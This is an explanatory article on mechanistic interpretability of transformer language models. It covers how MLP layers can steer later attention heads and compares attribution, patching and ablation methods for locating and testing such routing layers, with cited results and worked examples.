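# Identifying and testing causal routing roles of MLP layers in fine-tuned language models

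## What does it mean for an MLP layer to route information?

A large language model processes text as short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part, known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts produce a given behaviour, and how. Much of the field's work assumes that attention moves information between token positions, while MLP layers process or add to the information at each position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe attention heads as routing information across positions, and MLP layers as combining features and recalling facts within one position.

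This description of the architecture is correct, but it leaves out one kind of cause. An MLP layer cannot carry anything from one word to another, but later attention heads use the vector it writes to compute which words to attend to. Changing that vector may therefore make a later head copy from a different word. When it does, the MLP layer has routed the copied information, even though it neither supplied that information nor moved it.

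### The parts of one layer

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the update for one layer as two additions:

x′ = x + Attn(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer, and Norm rescales it to a standard size. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one raw score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

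*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each component reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, so what layer 3 writes is still there in layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. Addition also makes a layer's effect easy to trace. If an MLP layer adds a vector m to the stream's current value x, a later matrix W outputs Wx + Wm instead of Wx (ignoring normalisation), and Wm is the MLP layer's contribution to that output.

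An attention head works on pairs of positions. At the reading position i it computes a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ. At every position j up to and including i it computes a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. Then:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the size of the query and key vectors. The weights Aᵢⱼ sum to one, so more attention to one position means less for the rest. Queries and keys set where the head reads, and values set what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of source tokens "completely separable" from what the head reads and how it writes it. The distinction between routing and content depends on that separation.

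An MLP layer takes the stream at a single position, projects it up to a larger number of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. In most recent models each neuron n has three weight vectors, which belong to the gate (gₙ), the up-projection (uₙ) and the down-projection (wₙ):

aₙ = SiLU(gₙ · x) × (uₙ · x)

output = Σₙ aₙ wₙ

SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones almost unchanged, so the gate sets how much of the up-projection gets through. Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate and apply a nonlinear function to uₙ · x directly. Neither version contains a term for any other position, so an MLP layer can only use information about earlier words that attention heads have already moved to the current position.

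### How a write can control later components

Suppose an MLP layer adds m to the residual stream at position i, and an attention head in a later layer computes its query from that position. The query changes by W_Q m, and the head's score for each source position j changes by (W_Q m) · kⱼ, before scaling. If that product is large for one source and small for the others, attention shifts towards that source. The values at the earlier positions don't change, so the head copies existing information from a different position.

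*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in a GPT-2-medium model that affects how much an attention head outputs. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the first token, which carries no meaning. For the median head, the vector copied from that token has a norm 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the first token is in effect switched off. The researchers scored neuron–head pairs by how closely the neuron's output weights, passed through the head's query matrix, align with the first token's key. They then removed a high-scoring layer 4 neuron's contribution from the input of one layer 5 head, leaving every other component's input unchanged. When the neuron's activation was positive, removing it made the head attend less to the first token and increased the head's output. The paper shows five more neurons that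 increase or decrease a head's output.

A write m can also affect attention through the key at the source position. It changes that key by W_K m, which changes the attention score from every later position to this source, whereas a change to a query affects attention from only one position. The effect of a write at the source is also harder to interpret, because the same stream feeds the value matrix, so W_V m changes what the heads copy.

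The best evidence on keys comes from work on attention sinks, this tendency to attend to the first token regardless of its content. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to its first MLP layer. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position number to the token's embedding. The first MLP layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few extremely large coordinates, and the key matrices of later heads are sensitive to those coordinates. A learned bias in the queries then raises the attention score of position 1 for every query position.

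Ran-Milo and colleagues ran the model on 300 short texts and measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to position 1. Swapping the MLP-transformed position signal between positions 1 and 2 reduced this attention from 0.563 to 0.035. Swapping the raw position vectors left it at 0.557, so the later heads depend on the MLP-transformed signal. Zeroing the three columns of the key matrices that read the large coordinates lowered it to 0.367, while zeroing three random columns had no effect. Skipping every MLP layer only halved it, to 0.283, so the MLP signal is a large part of the cause but not all of it.

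Larger models show something similar. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first MLP layer's write in LLaMA3 8B at only the first token. In the intact model, between 85% and 100% of the heads in a layer gave that token at least 0.3 of their attention on average. After the removal, no heads did so in any layer. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the oversized first-token vector in more than one stage, so removing a single stage has only a partial effect. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which one layer amplifies the first token's vector until its keys and queries hardly vary between inputs, and the sinks appear in the layers after it. These studies measure the attention pattern itself, so they establish that an MLP write can change where later heads read. However, they mostly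 document heads contributing less. None of them shows the more interesting claim, that an MLP layer can steer a head from one informative word to another, and none compares a base model with a fine-tuned one.

A write can also affect neurons in later MLP layers at the same position. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) measures how strongly an attention head activates a neuron by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. The same calculation works for MLP writes because they are also added to the residual stream. Gated neurons closely resemble attention, because a write that aligns with the gate weights gₙ but not the up-projection weights uₙ leaves the up-projection unchanged and affects only whether the result gets through.

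There is little direct evidence that MLP layers switch later neurons in this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies late neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond when a text repeats itself. These neurons stay active when the heads that detect repetition supply only their average output, so a generic signal of repetition seems to be enough to activate them. The paper suggests that later MLP layers or heads probably pass this signal on, but does not show this.

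The term "routing" has no settled meaning in this area. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) uses "binary routing" in its subtitle for switching inside a single feed-forward layer, which is different from that layer's effect on later attention heads. Routing has a third meaning in mixture-of-experts models, where trained routers send each token to a few of many parallel MLP blocks.

### Supplying content and writing to the output

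An MLP layer can matter a great deal without routing information, most simply by supplying the information itself. If the layer adds a vector m to the residual stream at a source position, and a later head reads from that position with the same attention weights as before, the head now copies W_V m along with the rest. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition and distinguish it from Q- and K-composition, which alter the attention pattern. They developed these categories for pairs of attention heads in small models without MLP layers. The algebra also applies to MLP layers because they write to the same residual stream, but the paper's measurements don't show how often MLP layers use each route.

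Researchers who modify attention sinks make the same distinction. *BOS Summary* (2026) sorts earlier interventions into those that change how much attention the first token receives and those that change the information it carries, for instance by injecting features of the context into it.

The other alternative is that the layer affects the output directly. *Universal Neurons* multiplies each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and finds many neurons with a clear effect on the logits, including one that raises the logits of integers between 1700 and 2050, roughly the range of years. Such neurons become more common after the model's midpoint. One neuron in the final layer, however, has output weights that barely affect any logit directly. Its activation increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales down everything else in the stream. This makes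 the model's prediction less confident but leaves the ranking of tokens mostly unchanged.

Readout converts an internal signal into output probabilities, and late MLP layers seem to do much of it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a trigger that makes a model continue in French. The last MLP layer turns the hidden trigger signal into higher scores for French tokens and accounts for about 63% of the total causal effect, roughly three times as much as the next component. That layer cannot be routing information, because no attention head comes after it, so picking the component with the largest effect would not have identified a router here.

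### Definitions

Let F be a number that summarises the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference, the score of one output token minus the score of another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the causal effect of a component's output o as

ΔF(o) = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where "do" means that the experimenter overwrites o with õ, which may be zero or the output from a different run (activation patching). When everything after the component is recomputed, this is the total effect. The direct effect is what remains when the experimenter holds all later components at their original outputs, so that the change can reach the logits only along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the part that passes through later heads and MLP layers. Measured separately, the two need not add up to the total, because normalisation and softmax are nonlinear.

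A component's total effect can differ greatly from its direct effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that receive an image contradicting common knowledge about an object's colour. Most of the heads it classifies as causally important hardly ever place an answer token among their top predictions, yet removing them weakens the behaviour. They affect the output mainly through later components.

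Routing and content divide up the indirect effect. Take one later head, and let ΔA and Δv stand for the changes that an MLP write makes to its attention weights and values. The change in what the head collects is then

Σⱼ ΔAᵢⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Δvⱼ + Σⱼ ΔAᵢⱼ Δvⱼ

The first sum is old information read from new places, and its effect on F is the routing effect. The second is new information read from the old places, and its effect on F is the content effect. The third appears only when both the information and the places change, and it does not clearly belong to either effect.

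By this definition, an MLP layer routes only with respect to a particular later component, so a claim that "layer 12 routes" should also specify that component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gives an example from GPT-2 small, though it involves attention heads rather than MLP layers. The task is to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads, the Name Movers, copy a name to the end of the sentence. Other heads write a signal there about the name that occurs twice, which changes the Name Movers' query so that they avoid that name. The heads that write this signal get part of it from earlier heads, through their values. The same signal is therefore content for the heads that pass it along and routing for the Name Movers.

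### The older view of MLP layers as memories

Well before anyone asked whether MLP layers route, there was an influential account of what they store. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that the formula for an MLP layer without a gate is almost that of a lookup table. The input weights of a neuron act as a key that matches certain texts, and its output weights as a value that the layer adds when the key matches. (These keys and values are fixed weights, and have nothing to do with the keys and values of attention heads.)

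Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 passages that activated each one most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For many lower-layer neurons the passages shared a last word, while for higher-layer neurons they shared a topic, such as television shows. Results for the second half of the claim varied by layer. The researchers treated each neuron's output weights as a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the neuron's top passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

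*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the MLP layer as keys that select feature vectors. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) applies the usual division of labour between MLP layers and attention to multilingual reasoning. When the researchers patched MLP layers, the effects had nearly the same profile by depth for all 20 language pairs, but when they patched attention, the profiles diverged. They take this as consistent with MLP layers storing language-independent facts while attention does the routing. It is, but patching a whole MLP layer and looking at the final output measures a total effect, which would look the same if part of it ran through the queries of later heads.

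Claiming that a layer stores something means describing which inputs activate its neurons and which vectors it then adds, while claiming that it routes means describing what later components do with those vectors. A neuron can do both if it matches a pattern perfectly, as a memory should, and adds a vector whose main use is to change a later head's query. The lower-layer neurons that Geva and colleagues could not read as predictions could include many that do this. Geva and colleagues suggested that lower layers use a different coding from the output, which may well be true of many of these neurons, but their experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from routing.

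### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model, on a narrower set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or answer in a certain style. The base and fine-tuned models have the same architecture, so researchers can subtract one model's weights from the other's, matrix by matrix, and compare what each component does on the same input.

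LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a widely used fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The choice of which matrices get adapters affects how a change in routing can be explained. If only MLP layers have adapters, every later attention head keeps its original query, key and value matrices, so a change in where it reads must come from a change in the residual stream that reaches it. If the attention matrices are also adapted, the head may read elsewhere because its own weights have changed.

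Activations alone do not show which of these has happened. Sun and colleagues warn that a component may look decisive during a run because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even though the training changes that matter are in those layers' weights.

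## How are candidate layers found?

In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, the output of the MLP in layer 10 reaches 704 later heads, and each head can receive it through its query, key or value. That makes more than 2,000 connections for a single MLP layer, before counting those to later MLP layers. Researchers therefore rank components or connections with a fast estimate first, then run exact experiments only on the top-ranked ones. To find a routing layer, the estimate must capture effects that pass through later components, which several common estimates do badly or not at all.

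### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method relies on every component adding its output to the residual stream. Let m be what an MLP layer wrote at the last position, w_y and w_z the unembedding vectors of a right and a wrong answer, and s the number by which the final normalisation divided the stream. The layer's direct contribution to the logit difference is then

DLA(m) = (w_y − w_z) · m / s

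One forward pass gives m for every layer, so computing it takes almost no compute beyond that pass. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a similar method, the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the whole unembedding matrix to show which tokens get the highest logits.

The score leaves out everything that later components do with m. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that direct effects cannot locate components that contribute only through later components. They add that any component at an earlier position has a direct effect of zero, since only the last position's stream produces the next token. GPT-2's first MLP layer creates the attention sink by changing a key at position 1, and that write would score zero however many heads it affects. A layer that acts on queries at the last position could get almost any score, depending on whether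 its write also points towards one of the answers. A high score suggests readout, but a low score doesn't help distinguish a router from an irrelevant layer.

### Activation patching and the choice of corruption

Activation patching measures the total effect, so it does pick up effects through later components. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, where the behaviour occurs, and on a corrupted prompt, where it doesn't, and stores the activations from the clean run. A third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one component's output with the stored clean value and recomputes everything after it. The usual score is the share of the behaviour that returns:

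recovery = (F_patched − F_corrupted) / (F_clean − F_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, recovery is 0.5. The score can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and it becomes unstable when the two prompts give similar values of F. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the clean activation it replaces.

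There are two common ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds random noise to the embeddings of some tokens, which damages all the information the model could get from them. The other uses a matched counterfactual prompt that differs in one respect. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer but keeps the grammar and the two candidate names the same. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactuals, which only set a component to a value that it takes on some actual input. It also stresses that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the researcher swaps in a random third name, the experiment instead measures how the model ranks the right name above a random one.

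Patching between two versions of a sentence can miss a layer that does routing. Suppose an MLP layer writes a signal meaning roughly "a name comes next", and a later head uses it to find names. The signal is the same in both versions, so patching it from one to the other changes nothing and the layer scores zero. Adding noise instead might reveal the layer, but it would also pick out every component that depends on any information about the affected words. Kramár and colleagues mention the same problem for attention heads, whose queries may have negligible patching effects because they don't change between the two prompts.

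Scores for whole circuits (sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour) also depend on the replacement values. *CircuitKIT* (2026) selected about 70% of the neuron-level units in Llama-3.2-1B for the two-names task. The selection scored a perfect 1.00 under patching but 0.24 when the evaluation set the remaining units to zero.

Exact patching takes one forward pass per component and prompt. This is practical for whole MLP layers, because a 32-layer model needs only 32 patched runs per prompt if the researcher patches all positions together. Patching each neuron at each position takes far more runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such combinations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

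### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient. Let a be a component's activation in the original run, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and δ = a′ − a. Treating F as a function of this one activation, a Taylor expansion gives

F(a + δ) = F(a) + ∇F(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The left side minus F(a) is the exact patching effect. Dropping every term after the gradient leaves the estimate:

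effect ≈ ∇F(a) · δ

Two forward passes give a and a′ for all components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each pair of prompts therefore takes three passes, however many components the researcher scores.

Edge attribution patching extends this method to connections between components. The input to a later component v is the sum of all earlier outputs, so patching only the connection from u to v changes that input by u′ − u, ignoring normalisation. The estimated effect is this difference times the gradient of F with respect to v's input. An attention head has separate gradients for its query, key and value inputs, so each pair of MLP layer and head gets three scores. A large query or key score suggests that the MLP layer has a routing role, while a large value score suggests that it supplies content.

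*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the approximation's estimates for individual connections with exact patching and found a weak fit (R² = 0.27). The estimates were roughly twice the size of the true effects.

Underestimates do more harm when the aim is to find routers. If only one attention score changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, which is nearly flat when the attention weight is close to 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). Suppose a source word has a weight of 0.001 and an MLP write raises its score by 7. The weight rises to about 0.52, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.007. Plain attribution patching can therefore miss almost all of the effect when an MLP turns a head towards a word it had ignored, which would be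 the clearest case of routing.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only from the weights onwards. This fix applies only when the patched activation is itself a query or a key, so the estimate for an earlier MLP layer still depends on a gradient that passes through the flat part of the softmax.

Gradient-based estimates can also fail when a layer's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if a layer raises the logit difference by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through later components, overestimating the reduction by 5% shrinks the estimated total effect from 0.1 to 0.005. One remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer.

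In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the method's error to nonlinearities in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the neuron, and the two were barely correlated. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching.

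Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that attribution patching was accurate for most of the units they studied in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but underestimated the effects of units in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. This matters for finding routing layers because, in the work on attention sinks, the first MLP layer was the one that changed where later heads read.

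### What integrated gradients repair

Instead of trusting the gradient at one end, integrated gradients average it over points on the way from a to a′:

effect ≈ (1/N) Σₖ ∇F(a + (k/N) δ) · δ, for k = 0, …, N − 1

With enough steps, the average converges on the exact effect, because integrating a derivative along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. In the attention example, the true rise is 0.52. Averaging over ten steps gives an estimate of 0.43, while using a single gradient gives 0.007.

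Using N steps along a path takes N times as many gradient computations, and more if each layer needs its own path. Marks and colleagues used ten steps and got much better estimates for the first MLP layer. A variant that needs less compute moves the input embeddings step by step and lets all activations change together. Computing paths for individual heads takes a great deal of compute in larger models. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task at 8 billion parameters. They propose computing the missing second-order term ½ δᵀHδ instead, which takes one extra backward pass per component.

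Neither correction works equally well across tasks and models. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients reduced this error from 18.1% to 3.3% for the two-names task in GPT-2. For factual recall, the error fell only from 51.7% to 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B and from 68.7% to 63.9% in Pythia-410M. The factual prompts used a random replacement token, a cruder change than swapping names, which may explain part of the gap. But early MLP layers take part in factual recall, so the estimates are poor on a task where someone looking for MLP candidates would want good ones.

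### How the methods score on benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods. A method ranks all connections in a model, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, patching the rest with counterfactual activations. At each size it calculates faithfulness, which has the same form as the recovery score but uses a model with every component ablated as its zero point. One summary, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. These are some of the published CMD scores on the two-names task and on hard science questions:

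| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
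| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients did best on average. Ranking whole components did much worse, probably because including a component brings in all its outgoing connections. Exact patching did worse than its approximation on Qwen, perhaps because it takes so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples. Like the gradient methods, exact patching also tests each connection separately, which is a poor way to predict what happens when many change at once.

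Methods that score well on MIB do not always find circuits that preserve the model's accuracy in other tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size. In the four larger models it tested, circuits found by edge attribution with integrated gradients kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while those found by ACDC, an older algorithm that removes connections one at a time by exact intervention, kept 79–99%. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a method based on the geometry of answer tokens scores comparably to edge attribution on MIB's measures.

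CPR can also reward a circuit for exaggerating the behaviour, because the excess adds area above 1. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared methods on twelve of MIB's model–task pairs. A method called MAttr beat the paper's own method on CPR, mostly through this kind of overshoot. On 1 − CMD, summed over the twelve pairs, MAttr scored 1.0 and the paper's method scored 9.1.

Ranking components correctly is yet another goal. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, a modified way of computing gradients, and evaluated it on MIB. Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating individual components on 12 of 13 tasks. MIB scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular MLP layer belongs on a candidate list, and they don't measure whether the layer routes.

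### Splitting a layer into features

A whole MLP layer does many things at once, and a single score averages over them. A transcoder is a second, wider network that learns to imitate one MLP layer with few active units at a time:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + c

Feature i switches on when the input x matches its reading vector eᵢ, and then adds its writing vector dᵢ to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder also produces such features, but it reconstructs the layer's output from that same output, so it describes the output without showing how the input led to it.

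Because features read and write linearly, researchers can trace the links between them. If normalisation is ignored, feature i contributes fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ) to the input of feature j in a later layer at the same position. Between positions, the contribution passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's value and output matrices. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these links for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output.

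The usual construction holds the attention weights fixed at their observed values, because the links would otherwise not be linear. This also leaves routing out of the links. If a feature only changes which token a later head attends to, its link through that head measures only the value it supplies, which may be zero. Finding such a feature requires tracing the attention score itself, for example by computing fᵢ (W_Q dᵢ) · kⱼ for each source position j. Fine-tuning makes this harder, because a transcoder that imitates the base model's MLP layer may not imitate the fine-tuned one.

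Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features and included each autoencoder's error as a separate unit. About 100 units explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour when choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, whereas explaining half of that behaviour took around 1,500 neurons. The error units are large, so the count of 100 makes the first circuit look simpler than it is. When a relative clause separated the subject and verb, one pathway used features that detect the clause's boundaries to move the subject's grammatical number to the end of the clause. Boundary detectors in MLP layers would be natural candidates for routing, but we can't tell from the circuit alone whether they affect later heads' queries or what those heads copy.

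### Observed traffic is a poor guide

Information flow routes, the last row in the table, use no gradients or interventions. They roughly measure how much each component receives from each source by comparing a component's output with the input of the next one. On the names task in Llama-3.1, they did worse than a random ranking.

An unusual architecture, block attention residuals, allows a more direct check. Each attention or MLP sublayer receives a softmax-weighted average of earlier representations, grouped into blocks of layers, instead of a plain sum of all earlier outputs. "Routing" here means choosing between depths, not between words, and the weights are visible.

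Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied such a model with 0.6 billion parameters. On 200 synthetic prompts, the model had to choose which of four options was the value paired with a given key. Javadov removed one type of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and measured the drop in the correct answer's log-probability. In the MLP sublayers, the original token embedding had an average weight of 0.228 and the current block 0.603. Removing the embedding lowered the log-probability by 6.38, and removing the current block lowered it by 1.25. If these are natural logarithms, the answer's probability fell by factors of about 590 and 3.5. Removing the most recently completed block, which had a weight of 0.085, lowered the log-probability by 0.06.

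Part of the mismatch comes from averaging over depth, because almost all of the embedding's effect arose in the first third of the layers. A weight also doesn't show whether the rest of the network could function without the information. Similarly, in ordinary attention, heads that put nearly all their weight on the first token copy almost nothing from it.

Javadov also loaded an ordinary Qwen3 model into the same architecture with a fixed schedule of weights. The resulting table of routing weights looked orderly, with 0.840 on the current source, even though the weights did not depend on the input. The evidence comes from one trained model with 54% accuracy on an artificial task, so the pattern may not recur elsewhere, but one model is enough to show that importance can't always be read from the weights.

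### From cheap screen to exact test

Researchers usually rank connections by attribution and then confirm the highest-ranked ones with targeted patching or ablation, as the survey by Zhang and colleagues describes. Kramár and colleagues measure each component's effect exactly by patching it, in descending order of estimated effect. This removes false positives but can miss components that were ranked too low to be tested. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

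Zhang and Wang first compute a reliability score for each component by dividing the size of the second-order term by the first-order estimate. They then correct only the components where this ratio is high. On GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

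A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that the estimates' errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components, took the median error and shifted the estimates for all the others by that amount. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the top-ranked neurons.

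The search can start by measuring the effect of each whole MLP layer exactly. Kramár and colleagues doubt that gradients approximate such large changes well and suggest ordinary patching, which takes little compute at this scale. The next stage keeps layers with a large total effect and a small direct effect, and uses edge attribution into the queries and keys of later heads to select heads to examine. Saturated attention can hide a strong link from the gradient, so it is safer to recompute the attention weights with the MLP layer's patched output. The last step is path patching, which changes the layer's output only where the chosen head reads it.

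## What does removing a layer's output show?

After screening has produced a short list of MLP layers, researchers usually ablate each one by replacing its output with something uninformative, to measure the layer's total effect on the behaviour F. The measured effect depends heavily on the replacement, and researchers have not agreed on which one to use.

### Kinds of ablation

Let m(x) be an MLP layer's output on prompt x. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of prompts, usually with a separate average for each token position. Resample ablation uses the layer's output on another prompt drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched prompt, as activation patching often does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fifth method, which uses the constant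 vector that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of the average over x of KL( M(x) ‖ M(x; m ← a) )

Here M(x) is the intact model's distribution over the next token, and the KL divergence measures how far the ablated model's distribution is from it. There is no formula for a*, so the researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They compared the methods on the two-names task by separately ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. The last column gives the average loss from ablating one component.

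| Ablation | What replaces the output | What the result measures | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Whether the model needs any output here, including a constant one | 0.0584 |
| Mean | The average output | Whether it needs the part that varies across the reference set | 0.0405 |
| Resample | The output on a random prompt | What happens when the output describes a different prompt | 0.0559 |
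| Counterfactual | The output on a matched prompt | Whether it needs the detail that differs between the two prompts | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | The best constant | How well the model can do without any input-specific output | 0.0035 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Li and Janson explain the gap by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the removal of information that the component supplied, while "spoofing" is the harm done by false information in the replacement. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, which gives a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain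 of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above that of a* comes from spoofing. This is a good reason to distrust large effects under zero ablation. But a layer can also matter through a signal that hardly varies across prompts, and optimal ablation is designed not to count such signals.

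### Why zero and mean ablation can disagree

Suppose an MLP layer writes a signal of strength s at the last position, and a later head reads it through its query. The head splits its attention between a name and the first token, putting a weight of sigmoid(s − 2) on the name. The logit difference is four times that weight. The layer writes s = 6 on half the prompts and s = 4 on the other half.

In the intact model, the weight on the name is 0.98 or 0.88, and the logit difference averages 3.73. Zero ablation sets s to 0, which cuts the weight to 0.12 and reduces the average logit difference by 87%, to 0.48. Mean ablation sets s to 5 on every prompt, and the logit difference rises slightly, to 3.81. Resampling shuffles the values of s, which are 6 or 4, between prompts and leaves the average logit difference at 3.73.

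All three results are correct, because the head depends on the signal's presence but not on its variation. This layer acts only by changing where a head reads, so it is a pure case of routing. Of the methods in the table, only zero ablation is sure to detect it. Patching between two versions of a sentence also misses constant signals, because they are the same in both versions.

A different reference set would change the result. Suppose the average came from general text, in which the layer wrote s = 5 on 5% of prompts and nothing on the rest. The mean would be 0.25, and mean ablation would cut the logit difference to 0.59, almost as much as zero ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* took its averages from sentences with three unrelated names. Every original sentence repeats one name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved the signal that a name occurs twice. The paper also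 averaged separately within each sentence template, since the same position holds a verb in one template and a noun in another. The researchers had found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a layer's average output as a fixed offset.

Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to replace a component's output with if the rest of the model is linear in that output and the loss is squared distance. This justification is especially weak for a layer suspected of routing, because attention weights go through a softmax, which is nonlinear.

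### Necessity without sufficiency or routing

If F falls after an ablation, the layer's output was necessary for the behaviour on those prompts, given the replacement used and an otherwise intact model. That does not show that the output is sufficient. For example, a later neuron might fire only when two earlier layers both write to it. Removing either layer's signal stops the neuron, but adding one signal to a run that lacks both does not make it fire. If the neuron instead fires when either layer writes to it, each signal is sufficient, but removing only one has no effect.

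Ablation also can't establish routing, because it changes every path out of the layer at once. The logit difference could fall by 2 because a later head attends to a different word, or because it attends to the same word but copies a less useful vector from it. Recording attention patterns during the ablation can rule out routing through attention if no later head's attention changes. It can't confirm routing, because a change in attention may be unrelated to the fall in F.

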